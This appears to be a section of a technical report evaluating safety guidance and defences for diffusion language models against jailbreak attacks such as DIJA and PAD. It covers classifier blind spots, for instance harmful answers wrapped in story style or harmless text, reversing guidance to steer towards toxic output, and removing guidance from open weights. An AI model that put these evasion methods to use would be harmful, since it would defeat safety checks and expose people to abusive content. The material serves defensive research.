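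The researchers would vary the guidance strength and compare toxicity at equal text quality. They would also need a fixed version of a separate grader, human ratings, and answers of several hundred tokens. The prompts should include ordinary requests, hostile openings, and harmless text in several dialects. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it came from, would be a convenient first pair, although they are not truly matched because DiffusionGemma had extra training and is less accurate.

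## Adversarial prompts and misuse

Most tests of guidance use neutral openings or hostile ones found on the web. Adversarial prompts are a harder test because their writers can keep revising them until the model complies. In both diffusion and autoregressive models, these prompts exploit the classifier's mistakes and the fact that the operator usually fixes the guidance strength in advance.

### How a prompt can outweigh guidance

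With a prompt included, the rule from the first section becomes

p(text | prompt, attribute) ∝ p(text | prompt) × p(attribute | text)^γ

The prompt affects only the first factor. Suppose the model has two possible replies, a harmful one that the classifier gives a 0.1 probability of being safe and a harmless one that it gives 0.9. Guidance then divides the odds of the harmful reply by 9^γ for any prompt. The table shows the probability of the harmful reply.

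| Prompt | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| Adversarial prompt | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Stronger adversarial prompt | 99.9% | 99.1% | 92.5% | 13.2% |

Keeping the probability of a harmful reply at 1% requires no guidance for the ordinary request, a guidance strength γ of 3.1 for the first adversarial prompt, and 5.2 for the second. An operator who sets γ for the worst prompt also applies it to every ordinary request, which makes those replies less fluent.

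Some methods, including the NOT operator and the gate that Lee and colleagues use, adjust the strength of their correction to the draft, but this helps only when they detect the harm. In the Safety-Aware Denoiser, Yusuf and colleagues compute the unsafe prediction as if the prompt were empty, so that one list can serve every request, including unforeseen attacks. An adversarial prompt therefore hardly strengthens the correction.

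### Harm that the classifier misses

In the example, the classifier recognised the harmful reply and scored it 0.1. If the same harm comes in an unfamiliar form and scores 0.6, guidance divides the odds of the harmful reply by only 1.5^γ. At γ = 4, the first adversarial prompt then produces the harmful reply 64% of the time instead of 0.1%. If both replies score the same, guidance doesn't change the odds at any strength.

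Style alone can cause such errors. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in several styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the answers read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and another classifier, WildGuard, missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. When Eiras and colleagues surrounded the harmful answers with harmless text, WildGuard labelled all of them safe.

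HarmBench's classifier has 13 billion parameters. The probe that steers DGLM has 769, so it is unlikely to cope better with unfamiliar wording.

### Searching for a passing score

Guidance also makes classifier errors more common in the output, because it searches for text that scores well. Suppose a program keeps generating replies until the classifier passes one, and the classifier passes 95% of harmless replies and 5% of harmful ones. For the ordinary request above, only 0.05% of the accepted replies are harmful. For the two adversarial prompts, the figures are 32% and 98%.

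Gradient methods can make this worse because they steer the text towards the classifier's errors, rather than encountering them only by chance. For example, SSD-LM's guiding classifier rated the model's longest outputs five points higher than an independent classifier did.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, all from four autoregressive models. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at matching these labels. One attack sampled many answers and kept the one most likely to count as harmful, and a disproportionate share of its apparent success came from the judge's mistakes. Guidance searches in the opposite direction, for text that a classifier rates as safe, so the classifier's errors would make a system look safer than it is.

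The chance-level result applies to hard cases, since the sample included only answers that a judge had already flagged. In the baseline test by Eiras and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 was right 92% of the time.

### The Safety-Aware Denoiser under attack

Attacks designed specifically for diffusion language models sharply increase the rate of harmful output. Yusuf and colleagues tested their method against two of these attacks, DIJA and PAD, and against unmodified benchmark prompts.

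The main benchmark was WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts meant to get around safeguards. Each model generated 128 tokens in 64 denoising steps, with the correction active for roughly the first 18. The unsafe list contained 1,000 model-written answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. HarmBench's classifier evaluated the output, and the table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Safety-Aware Denoiser |
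|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | Original prompts | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | DIJA | 59.5% | 57.4% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | PAD | 45.6% | 29.6% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Original prompts | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | DIJA | 64.3% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | PAD | 43.6% | 29.0% |
| Dream-Instruct | Original prompts | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Dream-Instruct | DIJA | 61.7% | 54.8% |
| Dream-Instruct | PAD | 15.4% | 14.8% |

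On both LLaDA models, the Denoiser cut PAD's success rate by about a third and hardly affected DIJA's. These are best-case figures, because each is based on the lowest success rate among the settings that Yusuf and colleagues tried.

Results on other benchmarks were similar. On LLaDA-Instruct, PAD's success rate fell by 10.5 points on HarmBench, 14.2 on AdvBench and 17.0 on JailbreakBench, while DIJA's fell by 1.5, 0.4 and 6.0. PAD's rate fell least on HarmBench, even though the method's unsafe list came from that benchmark, which should have helped. Some rates rose slightly, such as DIJA's on LLaDA 1.5 with HarmBench prompts, which rose by 2.8 points.

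In the two-reply example, guidance divides the odds of harm by the same factor for every prompt. But in these tests on LLaDA-Instruct, it halved the odds under PAD and reduced them by only 8% under DIJA. Yusuf and colleagues suggest that their method works best against attacks that succeed by setting the direction of the text early, while the correction is active. The prompt stays in the model's input at every step, so it can keep influencing the text after the correction stops.

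Lee and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Their defence hides most of the prompt before the model rewrites a suspicious answer. Removing this step raised DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 63.4% to 82.0%. On Dream, DIJA's success rate was 77.9% when 60% of the prompt was hidden and 26.5% when all of it was hidden. But with the whole prompt hidden, the model has no request to answer, so the 26.5% figure is little evidence of a useful defence.

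They also found that signs of harm persist once they are in the draft. In successful attacks on LLaDA, 72% of the committed tokens whose activations indicated harm still had such activations 96 steps later. Checking earlier therefore stopped more attacks. On Dream, DIJA succeeded 59.3% of the time when the program checked the answer a quarter of the way through, and 76% when it checked only at the end.

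Even so, when Lee and colleagues tested their full defence on LLaDA, it only reduced DIJA's success rate from 86.4% to 64.1% on HarmBench and from 89.0% to 70.1% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

### Combining defences

Yusuf and colleagues also combined the Denoiser with three existing defences. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a reference model assigns low probability. A safety reminder adds a short instruction to the prompt. DiffuGuard checks the draft and masks unsafe parts for the model to rewrite. The table shows attack success rates on LLaDA-Instruct with WildJailbreak prompts.

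| Other defence | DIJA | DIJA, with Denoiser | PAD | PAD, with Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 29.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 12.2% | 11.9% | 41.3% | 37.7% |
| Safety reminder | 60.8% | 58.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| DiffuGuard | 51.7% | 50.9% | 46.4% | 30.2% |

Adding the Denoiser lowered the success rate in every row, but the simpler defences lowered it more where they worked. The filter alone cut DIJA's success rate by about four fifths, and the reminder alone cut PAD's by about two thirds. The effects are not additive, since the Denoiser did worse against PAD with the filter than without it. Yusuf and colleagues did not report results for the filter and the reminder together, which would be the obvious pairing against both attacks.

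None of these defences is reliable across models and prompts. On Dream, the filter reduced DIJA's success rate from 61.7% to 13.2% on WildJailbreak, but only from 56.2% to 56.0% on HarmBench. DiffuGuard reduced the WildJailbreak rate to 6.4%. However, Lee and colleagues found that DiffuGuard raised DIJA's success rate on Dream from 35.8% to 56.7% with JailbreakBench prompts. The two groups used different judges and settings, so their figures are not directly comparable.

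A low rate can also reflect ruined text. In one example from Yusuf and colleagues, the filter left only the word "assistant", and DiffuGuard produced a jumble of repeated words.

### The missing refusals

Without guidance, LLaDA-Instruct refused most of the benchmark prompts in their original wording. With the Denoiser, it refused almost none of them, yet the measured rate of harm hardly changed, which is the most puzzling result.

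| Benchmark | Refused, no defence | Refused, Denoiser | Harmful, no defence | Harmful, Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 87.4% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| HarmBench | 67.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| AdvBench | 99.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 97.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Yusuf and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so their count misses refusals worded differently. They write that the Denoiser replaced flat refusals with "topical engagement", meaning the model discusses the subject without giving harmful help. But both of their printed examples come from the diffusion-specific attacks, so readers cannot check how the model responded to the original prompts.

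In the examples, the guided model engaged with harmful requests in very different ways. Under PAD, it answered a request to encourage violence with an apology and advice on discouraging violence. When asked under DIJA for a campaign against hiring disabled people, it proposed raising awareness of stereotypes about them, but it also kept an objective that restated the campaign's discriminatory aim. Llama Guard labelled this answer safe, which Yusuf and colleagues consider a mistake.

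Garbled or irrelevant text is another possible explanation, since it would contain no refusal phrase and might not count as harmful. Yusuf and colleagues note that too strong a correction can disrupt denoising, so some loss of quality is plausible. The unsafe list could also have contributed if any of its 1,000 answers were refusals, because the method would then have steered the model directly away from refusal phrases.

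### Whether the judges are reliable

The two judges disagree about these results. On the original prompts, Llama Guard 3 often flagged more responses as unsafe with the Denoiser than without it. For example, when Yusuf and colleagues combined the Denoiser with the safety reminder, the unsafe rate for LLaDA-Instruct on AdvBench rose from 0% to 6.0%. With DiffuGuard, the rate on HarmBench rose from 4.6% to 11.8%.

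Yusuf and colleagues attribute such increases mainly to false alarms. They argue that Llama Guard reacts to the change from refusing to engaging, and cite Eiras and colleagues' finding that style affects Llama Guard's judgements. They note that JailbreakBench has about 100 prompts, so a rise of one to three points there could be due to chance. Chance cannot explain the larger increases on the bigger benchmarks, and they acknowledge that only human labels could rule out a real rise in harm.

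The cited study gives more reason to doubt HarmBench's classifier than Llama Guard. The storytelling style raised Llama Guard's false alarm rate by six percentage points, but it raised the share of harmful answers missed by HarmBench's classifier by 24 points. If the Denoiser changes the style of the output, the HarmBench figures may be too low.

Llama Guard also found a much smaller improvement against PAD. Each cell shows the rate of harmful output without and then with the Denoiser.

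| Test | HarmBench's classifier | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, WildJailbreak, with DiffuGuard | 46.4% → 30.2% | 46.8% → 40.8% |
| LLaDA 1.5, WildJailbreak, with DiffuGuard | 45.2% → 28.6% | 43.4% → 35.2% |
| LLaDA 1.5, JailbreakBench, no other defence | 53.0% → 38.0% | 56.0% → 52.0% |

The Denoiser probably reduces PAD's success rate, since both judges' scores show a reduction in each of these tests. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the headline drop of 16 points is based on the judge whose scores show the larger reduction.

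A very large undetected rise in harmful answers to the original prompts is unlikely. If HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of harmful answers, as it did with stories, the true rate on WildJailbreak would be about 6.6% instead of 4.2%. The classifier would have had to miss about nine in ten harmful answers for half of the lost refusals to have become harmful. A small increase is quite possible, and people would need to read a sample of the answers to check.

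### Steering towards harm

Replacing "non-toxic" with "toxic" in the classifier term turns a safety control into a way to produce abusive text. In published experiments, Feynman-Kac steering raised the toxicity rate of MDLM's continuations from 0.3% to about 50%, and ILRR reached 71.2% on LLaDA.

Changing only the sign of the Safety-Aware Denoiser's correction makes it steer towards unsafe text instead of away from it. In the earlier example, the model gave "idiotic" a probability of 20% and the unsafe list gave it 60%. At β = 1, the normal correction lowers the word's probability to 4%, and the reversed one raises it to 60%. Yusuf and colleagues point out that the reversed form could steer towards desirable examples, such as biological sequences with a particular structure. They did not test this, and the formula does not restrict it to desirable examples.

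An and Han acknowledge the same risk for DLM-SWAI and recommend safety filters, auditing and access controls. Their results also provide the main counterargument, that safety training makes a model hard to steer towards toxicity. DLM-SWAI succeeded only 15.4% of the time.

This is weak evidence of general resistance. DLM-SWAI is a crude method, and An and Han tested it only on instruction-tuned models, so they could not separate the effect of safety training from the method's weakness. A plain prompt also produced toxic text 30.0% of the time, which suggests the models' resistance was limited.

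Anyone with a model's weights can also weaken its safety training. Shnaidman and colleagues showed that a user can suppress a diffusion model's refusals at generation time without retraining it. A person who wants harmful text can also start from a public base model that has not learned to refuse, such as MDLM or the base version of LLaDA. Safety training therefore makes misuse harder mainly for people who cannot choose or modify the model.

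### Who controls the sampler

Guidance is part of the program that runs the model, so whoever runs that program can change the guidance's strength, reverse it or switch it off. Removing it takes no skill, since the underlying model works without it. Because guidance is separate from the model, an operator can update a safety policy without retraining, but a user of an open model can also discard the policy entirely.

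With a hosted model, the provider runs the sampler and customers can change only the settings it offers. Inception's commercial model Mercury 2 is one example. LiteLLM, a library that connects software to models from many companies, lists its supported settings, which include temperature, output length, stop phrases, tools, output format and reasoning effort. The list has no classifier, guidance strength, negative prompt or logit bias. Logit bias, an option in OpenAI's interface, adds a chosen number to a token's logit and would allow a simple version of DLM-SWAI.

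One Mercury setting, called "diffusing", exposes the denoising process. Inception describes it as a way to visualise generation, with noisy tokens that the model gradually refines. A customer could in principle run a classifier on these drafts and cancel a request that looked harmful, but could not use the classifier's score to change the next draft. Microsoft Azure's *Mercury 2* page advertises "a rich set of tuning options", but the settings that LiteLLM and Inception document do not include guidance.

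Inception may use guidance internally even though it offers no public setting for it. A provider could apply guidance to every request without telling customers, and could also remove it to save time or computation. Customers would have to rely on the provider's word or on tests of the finished output.

Guidance is therefore most useful to an organisation that runs a model for other people, including one that hosts an open model such as DiffusionGemma in its own product, because its users can write adversarial prompts but cannot alter the sampler. Guidance offers no protection against someone who has downloaded the weights, who can get around it without an adversarial prompt.
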